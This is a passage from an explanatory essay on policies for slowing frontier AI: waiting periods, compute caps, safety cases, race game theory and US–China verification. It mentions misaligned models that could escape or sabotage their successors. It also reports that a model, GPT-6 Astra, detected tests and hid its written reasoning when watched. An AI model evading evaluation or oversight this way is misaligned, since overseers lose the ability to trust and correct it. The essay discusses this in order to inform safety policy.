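- *Public release* puts the model within reach of people who want to break into computers or design a virus. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, nobody can call it back.
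- *Adoption* in devices, services and infrastructure gives AI systems work and decisions that used to belong to people. Gradual disempowerment happens here.

The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone applies mainly to research, training and internal deployment, because such a system could escape before its developer released it. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". A rule that covered only released products would not apply to that work.

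Adoption affects the risk of extinction in one way, because fully automating mines, power stations and chip factories would end AI's dependence on people. Using a chatbot in an office falls far short of that level of automation.

### A kitchen speaker and an AI researcher

A kitchen speaker might play music and order groceries using a model its maker licensed a year ago. Selling another million of these speakers doesn't make any AI system more capable, so if the model couldn't take over the world from a data centre, it can't do so from people's kitchens. The speaker might leak private conversations or help a burglar, but privacy and product safety laws exist for such harms, and the maker can recall it.

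A company could finish training its strongest model and, the next day, set thousands of copies to work on its successor, before any customer has used the model. The extinction argument is about this case. If the copies are misaligned, they can shape a more capable system before anyone has had time to study them.

Internal use of this kind already seems to speed up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation by METR inside Anthropic in late 2026. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. IFP, a US think tank, notes that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. The results may differ because the acceleration is much clearer in data that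 include unreleased models.

Slowing the development of more powerful AI needn't affect the use of existing systems. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. Businesses could keep finding new uses for it, and researchers could keep studying it.

The two cases are connected in some ways. The speaker may rely on a model in a data centre, which the maker can replace overnight with a stronger one, and revenue from the speaker may help fund frontier research. A hostile system, if one already existed, could also make use of a hundred million connected speakers, cars and locks. A regulator could reasonably leave the speaker to ordinary product law while closely examining a new model that controls a power grid.

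Freezing the frontier would do much less about gradual disempowerment, because companies could go on replacing people with the models they already have. It might even speed the process up, since chips no longer used to train new models could serve customers instead. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends different tools for different dangers. It proposes a hard cap on computing power for AI research, because misalignment and catastrophic misuse could arrive suddenly, and a rising tax below the cap for harms that grow more gradually. For mass unemployment, it proposes taxing the use of AI systems above a certain capability, so that governments could influence how fast AI displaces workers. This last tax would also make useful services such as AI tutoring more expensive.

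### Protective technology first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The idea is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace. If AI will one day help people design viruses, it is much better to have fast vaccine production and good disease monitoring in place first.

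IFP recommends something close to this for AI research. The government would work out in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. IFP also wants more spending now on cybersecurity and biosecurity, which would be worth having even if the danger from automated research proved small. IFP thinks that under such a policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

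Protective research is hard to separate from dangerous research. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slower development, suggests getting around this by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use, so it would have little reason to cheat.

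But publication could also make the research worse. Companies wouldn't want to test safety methods on their best secret algorithms if they had to publish the details, so they might test the methods on something less relevant. The group would start with about 5% of computing power, allow some redactions, and raise the share only if the work produced more safety than capability.

### Learning from early release

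Supporters of *iterative deployment* think it is safest to release AI early, in limited form, and fix what goes wrong before releasing something stronger. Testers can't imagine everything that millions of users will try. Governments and schools also find it easier to prepare for a technology they have seen. If a company kept its models secret for five years and then released the strongest one, society would have to adapt to all five years of progress at once.

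Society learns from the release of AI models, but some kinds of learning need less release than others. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that safety researchers could learn a good deal from unreleased models if companies shared them. Preparing society mostly requires wide use, though frightening demonstrations can partly substitute for it.

Iterative deployment also takes time. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it becomes much harder if a freely available equivalent of a powerful model comes out while cyberdefenders are still dealing with the original. The argument for iterative deployment therefore supports small steps and openness more than speed. It is weakest in the highest-stakes case, a system that behaves well until it can overpower people, because releasing such a system teaches people little about it.

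Iterative deployment and differential technological development are compatible if the delay applies to a model's use in AI research and not to its public release. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then probably get a new model before it helped to build its successor, the reverse of the usual order today. That order makes sense for a model whose main danger is speeding up AI research, but not for one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

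### Waiting periods

The nine-month rule is a long version of a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause but wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, with an exemption for safety work.

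Under Amodei's proposal, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" triggers a wait. During the wait, staff can study the new model while older models continue to help with research, so the cycle slows but doesn't stop.

A company could evade the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as significant. It could also describe capability research as safety research, or update a model so continuously that nobody could say when its training ended. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping to build another model. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could do this with some practice, and would drop the safety exemption if companies abused it.

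Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would buy:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

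The second milestone is delayed more than the first, presumably because the delays add up. When developers have only an older model to help them, the next model takes longer to build, which in turn delays the one after it.

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

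These figures are all medians of wide ranges, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, and small delays support its view that present measures are too weak. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure. By these estimates, a short wait before a model is allowed to help with research delays danger more than a longer wait before one training run.

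Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work halves the remaining risk each year. A delay of two months would lower it to about 17.8%, and a delay of two or three days to about 19.9%. Under the same assumptions, the best wait for people now alive is 2.6 years in Bostrom's table. Two months might lower the risk more than this rough calculation suggests if the delay came late, when researchers had stronger models to study and to help them.

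It would also be a noticeable share of the time available if full automation is close. The AI Futures Project apparently puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 above 50%, while *Quickly, There's No Time* puts it somewhat below 50%.

### Caps on computing power

Governments could also limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that computing power is an attractive target because frontier AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. A cap can apply to a single training run or to all of a company's research, including experiments and copies of AI models that do research.

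The AI Futures Project would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. In its model, the rule takes effect once software engineering is fully automated, but it would like governments to try milder versions immediately. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause in frontier training.

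Companies could evade the limit by generating training data before it took effect, paying an outside firm to generate data for them, or training on records of what their own models did for customers. The AI Futures Project would ban the last two and let auditors work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Rodriguez raises a more basic problem. Limiting computing power slows AI only until developers learn to use that power more efficiently, just as limiting a car's fuel limits its speed only until engineers design a more efficient engine.

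Researchers disagree about how much a cap would achieve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length now doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years at the present pace but only eightfold at half the pace. But the model assumes that new algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, and it rules out runaway improvement through software alone, which is one of the dangers people most want a cap to prevent.

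Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 innovations that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use in pretraining. He concluded that caps on computing power alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. But among innovations that used significant resources, requirements roughly doubled each year, so a fixed cap might restrict innovation more later.

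A moderate cap on computing power may also slow AI progress less than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the one before. If that multiple is ten, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about a third of a step, and it would have to give up 90% to lose a whole one. This should reassure anyone who fears that a cap would destroy a company's lead, but it also means that a cap has to be severe to delay progress much.

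### Thresholds and safety cases

Waiting periods and caps slow everyone down whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A requirement to make a *safety case* would apply only when a company's model reached a certain capability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. A safety case is the company's argument, with evidence, that the model won't cause serious harm or escape control. If independent auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections.

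This is appealing because the delay would last as long as the problem. A company that could show its model was safe would hardly have to wait, while one that caught its model trying to sabotage its successor would have to withdraw that model. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer designs, even when slower or more expensive.

Westover thinks the method would fail at present because nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under great pressure to approve, and companies might then carry on as before with official approval. The two main kinds of evidence in a safety case would be the model's behaviour in tests and its written reasoning. Rodriguez reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell that it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its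 reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

Safety cases may also come too late. Westover compares them to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff. By the time a model reaches the threshold, it already exists, so thieves could steal it or it might try to escape. He also warns that auditors who demand too much could delay a safe model for years.

The AI Futures Project, whose blog published Westover's article, still thinks a well-run version of this system is the best option in the long term. It suggests that regulators could eventually limit each company to about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. That limit is very high. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%. The group compares its limit with the US limit for aircraft, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. It chose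 the 1% figure to illustrate what the United States might manage alone while staying ahead of China, assuming a 75% risk at full speed.

A government could also abuse safety cases. An official who disliked one company could declare its safety case unconvincing, whereas a cap on computing power applies to every company in the same way.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a finished model to a few testers, then to selected customers and finally to everyone, moving to the next stage only if the results so far are good. This is the usual way to carry out iterative deployment, and it delays both misuse and adoption. It works poorly if someone leaks the weights early, or if the developer rushes through the stages because a competitor has released something better.

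Staged release offers the least protection against losing control of a superintelligence. ChinaTalk points out that holding models back before release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. If a company waits six months before selling a model but uses it for research from the start, people outside the company will be six months further behind what it has. IFP worries that such a widening gap could concentrate power in the company.

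The four instruments therefore work best together. For example, a government could start with a cap and a waiting period, which require less judgement to apply, and rely more on safety cases as the science improves.

### Would progress catch up afterwards?

Bostrom worries that AI might advance suddenly after a pause, a common objection to slowing down. Researchers use the term *overhang* for the unused potential that builds up during the pause, such as extra chips and better algorithms.

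Suppose companies would otherwise build a dangerous system in three years, and a government stops larger training runs for the next two. If progress then resumes at its old rate, the system arrives in year five. If companies catch up completely, it still arrives in year three, but they go from today's level to the dangerous one in a single year. Even then, the pause doesn't bring the danger closer, but it takes away most of the time people would have had with the models in between. AI Impacts considers time just before dangerous systems arrive especially valuable.

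AI Impacts thinks the reality is somewhere between the two cases. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, so a huge run would probably go worse without smaller ones before it. A pause would also reduce the money, data and staff that AI products bring in, and how much AI tools speed up research. The objection applies only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies can evade it. It also doesn't apply to every kind of slowdown, since fewer chips would pile up if a measure made them more expensive.

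The recent past shows that an overhang can matter. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, partly because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI. But that growth took more than four years, with capacity doubling about every five months. A company could move its chips from serving customers to training much faster than that.

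The objection is therefore strongest against a strict pause that lets chips accumulate and then ends suddenly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period and could even shorten it. It favors restrictions that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises gradually.

### Would a pause end the investment?

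Others fear instead that progress would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the LessWrong forum, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the market, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. Progress would then depend only on the slow improvement of chips. Because wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, the post concludes that people should go ahead now.

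Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will pay for larger systems step by step, checking what the products earn before they invest more. A ban on selling AI would therefore hurt investment badly. A waiting period or a cap on research would still let companies earn money from the models they have, which is why the AI Futures Project reserves so much computing power for customers. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that present capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

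Sales of existing models might not keep investors interested, because many are betting on much stronger ones. Share prices would surely fall if governments ruled those out for several years. But a fall in investment wouldn't necessarily end progress permanently. Funding also fell during the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, and it returned when the technology improved.

The objection that a pause would drive away investment also conflicts with the fear that AI development would catch up suddenly afterward. Unused chips pile up only if someone keeps paying for them, so if investors leave, companies buy fewer chips and the overhang stays small. A short pause might create an overhang and a long one might drive investors away, but the same pause is unlikely to do both on a large scale. A cap that rose on a published schedule would reduce both problems, because companies could put new chips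 to use gradually and investors would know when to expect stronger models.

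## Can anyone slow down while rivals do not?

Two countries that both want to avoid a catastrophe may still race towards one, because each fears slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when racing really is the better choice.

In a simplified version of the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two equally advanced countries can each race towards superintelligence or pause until they know how to build it safely. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that races while the other pauses wins 80% of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 10, losing without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe does both countries the same amount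 of harm. The table gives one country's average result for three possible amounts of harm.

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 | Cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races, the other pauses | 5.6 | 3.2 | −5.2 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0.8 | −1.6 | −10 |
| Both race | 2.75 | −0.25 | −10.75 |

A country that races alone, for example, has a 68% chance of winning safely (0.8 × 0.85) and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe (0.8 × 0.15). If a safe win counts as 10 and a catastrophe as −10, the country's average result is 6.8 − 1.2, or 5.6.

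At that cost, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. A country that races gets 5.6 instead of 5 if the other pauses, and 2.75 instead of 0.8 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2.75 each, although each would get 5 if both paused.

If the loss from catastrophe is set at 30, each country still prefers to race if the other races, but now prefers to pause if the other pauses. The choice therefore depends on trust, and a country does better by pausing if it thinks the other is at least 43% likely to pause too. That threshold is 73% for a loss of 20 and 8% for a loss of 60. For a loss of 100, each country should pause even if the other races, because a second racer would raise the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 15%.

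Racing stops being the best reply to a rival's pause once the cost exceeds 15, which makes the gap between defeat and catastrophe more than one and a half times the gap between victory and defeat. Most people would surely say that extinction is that bad. But the threshold also depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. If they think racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the cost has to exceed 65 before they would respond to a pause by pausing too. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad extinction would be and still fail to agree on a pause, because they disagree about the risk.

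### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known earlier model is about cutting corners on safety rather than stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

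Suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.9 and its rival 0.6, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.3, the gap between their skills, the rival can win by taking almost no precautions, and it has nothing to lose by trying. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. One reason is that the best two teams are likely to be closer in skill when there are more teams. In one example, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and everyone knows all the teams' skills. Going from two teams to five then cuts the average gap between the best two from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

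They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill and their own. The leader in the example cut its safety level to 0.3 because it knew exactly how close its rival was. This weakens the case for rivals being open with each other. However, inspectors might be able to confirm that a country has kept a promise to stop without revealing how good its methods are.

### When does self-interest favour a moratorium?

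Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that a disaster could be no worse than total defeat. Roussel and colleagues let it be worse, and they replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. They measure the harm of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. If two countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, their formulas put the two turning points at about 1.6 and 8.9, close to the 1.5 and 7.5 in the simpler illustration.

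Two other conditions make a pause easier. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the lower turning point falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, because countries have less reason to fear defeat. It falls by about as much if the countries' abilities have half as much influence on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe this second condition as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so the condition represents uncertainty about who will win.

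An uneven race can produce a different outcome, called Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries raced or both paused, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then prefers to pause no matter what its rival does. The laggard prefers to race, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

The model's assumption most favorable to pausing is that a pause makes the technology completely safe. If a pause in the simpler illustration cut the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage, the cost at which a pause could hold would rise from 15 to about 58, because countries have little reason to give up a race for a pause that achieves little. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, whereas real leaders face elections, lobbying and more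 than one rival.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, a 2023 declaration by 28 countries and the new government institutes for AI safety. These are signs of concern, but weak evidence of how the leaders of the United States and China weigh catastrophe against defeat. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

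*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, observes that Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to assuming the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement. Leaders would have less reason to race if they believed a rival could soon copy the winner's technology, even if they thought AI no more dangerous than before.

### Three ways to lose a race

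Even a country that cares only about its own position has reasons not to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers: a rival may overtake the country, the race may start a war, and everyone may lose control of AI. Dung also worked on the moratorium model, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

The payoff table leaves out the danger of war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might let AI help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. Both sides could also expect to win a war, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

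Countries might also attack to prevent a rival from getting too far ahead. If AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences nearly perfect, it might remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence. But a government that feared losing its deterrent could still act rashly.

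Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a preventive war looks unlikely for now, because leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also think the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the risk.

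They conclude that the United States should work on AI safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. They think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who treat a race as inevitable could help start one. But intentions can change faster than a country can rebuild a lost lead, so their assessment is a better reason to talk to China than to rely on its restraint.

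### The argument for staying ahead

People who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead usually make two arguments. The first is that a careful leader can use its lead to work on safety, as the leading team does in *Racing to the Precipice*, while a leader with no margin has to cut corners. The second is that an authoritarian state that built superintelligence first might use it to make its rule permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if the technology worked perfectly.

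Slowing down can therefore backfire. A careful country might face a 15% risk of catastrophe at full speed, while a careless rival faces 30%. If the careful country has a 90% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30%, or 16.5%. If slowing down cuts its own risk to 10% but reduces its chance of winning to 70%, the total falls only to 16%. If the rival's victory would also bring a 20% chance of permanent tyranny, slowing down raises the total from 18.5% to 22%.

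The same calculation supports a smaller slowdown. If the careful country could cut its own risk to 10% and still win 85% of the time, the total risk would fall to 13%, or 16% counting the danger of tyranny. Whether to slow down depends on how much safety the country gains for the chance of winning it gives up. An AI-assisted coup could also bring tyranny to the careful country, even if it is a democracy.

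An Anthropic policy paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it, and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the paper's estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The conclusion isn't wrong just because it serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but readers should know that Anthropic sells frontier AI and competes with Chinese companies.

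Amodei also believes that a leading company can raise standards elsewhere, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes in his November essay that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing for both capability and safety leads others to do the same. That is a bad tradeoff if, as he thinks, even the best current safety standards are far too low.

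### How much safety does a lead buy?

More computing power does not guarantee a long lead in time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the gap is this small partly because of chip smuggling and Chinese use of American computing power through data centres abroad. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Chinese companies have also learned to get more out of the chips they have.

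Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If a launch today carried a 20% risk and safety work halved the remaining risk every year, a six-month lead would bring it down to about 14%, and getting below 1% would take more than four years. If the work halved the risk only every five years, six months would leave it at nearly 19%, and getting below 1% would take about 22 years. A lead of months would be useful in the first case, but most of the risk would remain in both.

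According to Kumari, Amodei thinks the United States could widen its lead over the next three to five years through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment and better protection against theft. A writer in The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The writer reads Amodei's proposal as an example of Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't, and points out that the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more rather than when it has fewer chips.

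The formulas in the moratorium model support both sides of this argument. A wider lead makes the laggard less willing to stop. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, a catastrophe must be 3.7 times as bad as winning is good before the laggard will match a pause, compared with 1.6 times when the two are evenly matched. But a wide enough lead makes the laggard's racing less dangerous. If the leader would win 99% of the time when both make the same choice, a laggard that raced while the leader paused would win only about 4% of the time. Export controls might therefore make a slowdown safer but an agreement harder to get.

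### Amodei, Lifland and MIRI

By late 2026, people who wanted slower progress disagreed mainly over whether to use the existing lead or seek an agreement that made a lead unnecessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought earlier calls to slow down made little sense because nobody could have used the time well, whereas present models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research.

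In November, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants companies in democracies to slow down together, but only as far as the American lead over China allows, as Kumari explains. He supports talks with China but doesn't make the slowdown at home depend on their success.

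Lifland replied on 1 December that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

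If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. This answers the objection that they would hand victory to China. But this plan assumes that the United States could recognise in time that the talks had failed, and that a pause wouldn't use up too much of its lead first.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at MIRI propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Because the researchers assume that the two countries don't trust each other, the treaty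 would rely on tracking chips and checking how they are used. The researchers think the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but admit that the political will does not exist.

Amodei assumes that safety research can make enough progress during a short delay. Lifland and MIRI doubt this, so their plans depend on China cooperating for far longer. Pessimism about alignment makes an agreement more necessary but no easier to reach. Someone who accepts Lifland's view of the danger and Amodei's view of the politics could conclude that no good plan is available.

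Amodei's statement is also ambiguous about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, and Zvi Mowshowitz would like him to say. If Amodei would support such a pause, his main objection is about China, and better verification might change his mind. If he would still oppose it, his case against pausing depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so he finds the objection about China weaker.

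Rivalry between companies is an obstacle too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that any pause would need all the leading AI companies and a credible way to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of that: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." But a government can force every company in its territory to slow down at once, and the AI Futures Project thinks the American government could do this today with almost no further preparation. No authority has that power over both the United States and China. Companies that coordinated on their own might break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government to help.

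### What would an agreement have to verify?

An agreement doesn't need perfect verification if countries can respond to cheating. In the first column of the table, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10 and racing is always the better reply. A country that secretly races during a pause gets 5.6 if nobody notices, but only 2.75 if the other country notices early enough to resume racing on equal terms. On average, cheating yields less than the 5 from an honest pause if the chance of early detection exceeds about 21%.

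Early detection is the hard part. Inspectors who discover a secret project after it has produced a superintelligence have discovered nothing useful. They would have to detect several kinds of cheating:

- *Hidden computing power*, such as a secret data centre or chips that a country has smuggled in or failed to declare.
- *Forbidden work on declared chips*, such as training a stronger model on machines that are supposed to serve customers.
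- *Secret research* into methods that need less computing power.
- *Stolen or transferred models*, which would let a country skip the expensive training that the agreement restricts.

Hidden computing power is probably the easiest to find. Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, so governments could record each one as it leaves the factory. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because a hundred thousand one-kilowatt chips need at least 100 megawatts of electricity and a way to get rid of the heat. Unregistered older chips would be harder to trace, and a country with its own chip factories could conceal some of its output.

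It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody has an instrument that measures the speed of self-improvement.

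Verifying how chips are used would therefore require inside access. Inspectors could examine records of what the chips had run, repeat a sample of the calculations to check the records, and interview staff. Evaluators embedded in American companies could develop some of these methods. However, a company letting in evaluators of its choice is very different from a government letting a military rival inspect its best data centres. Both countries would fear spying, and the inspectors would have to confirm what a chip was doing without learning the secrets of the model on it.

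Algorithms are harder still to monitor. A better training method may be a few pages of code, which a researcher can memorise or carry on a small drive. Unlike a data centre, it gives off no heat, and customs officers can't stop it. Inspectors might notice the experiments needed to develop it, but using it leaves less to find. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. An agreement that watched only large data centres would miss it.

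This is why MIRI's researchers would ban some research as well as large training runs. Inspectors could look for unusual hiring or for scientists who had stopped publishing, and governments could protect people who reported violations. These methods are less reliable than counting chips, and a ban on research would intrude much further into ordinary scientific life. An agreement on hardware alone could still help by gaining time, as long as governments used it and lowered the limits as methods improved.

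Amodei would start with agreements that are easier to keep. His proposals for cooperation with China range from banning uses such as AI-assisted biological weapons, to testing models for acute dangers, to limiting the speed of self-improvement, to a full pause. He argues that any agreement must either have strong verification or be modest enough that cheating wouldn't give one side a decisive military advantage. Modest agreements could build trust and give inspectors practice. But a ban on biological weapons does nothing to slow the arrival of superintelligence, and the agreements that matter most for preventing loss of control are the hardest to reach because they would need strong verification.

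China would also need a reason to join. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, and to give up throttling in return for pacing. If throttling means restricting China's access to chips, export controls would become something to bargain with rather than a way to stay ahead forever. The United States can't trade the controls away and also keep the lead they protect.

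## Who has called for slower development, and what has followed?

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published the first widely signed open letter about the risks of AI. Its signatories, who included Hawking, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted more research on making AI safe and useful, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to slow down. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams for such research.

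### From research to restraint

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute called for a pause in an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

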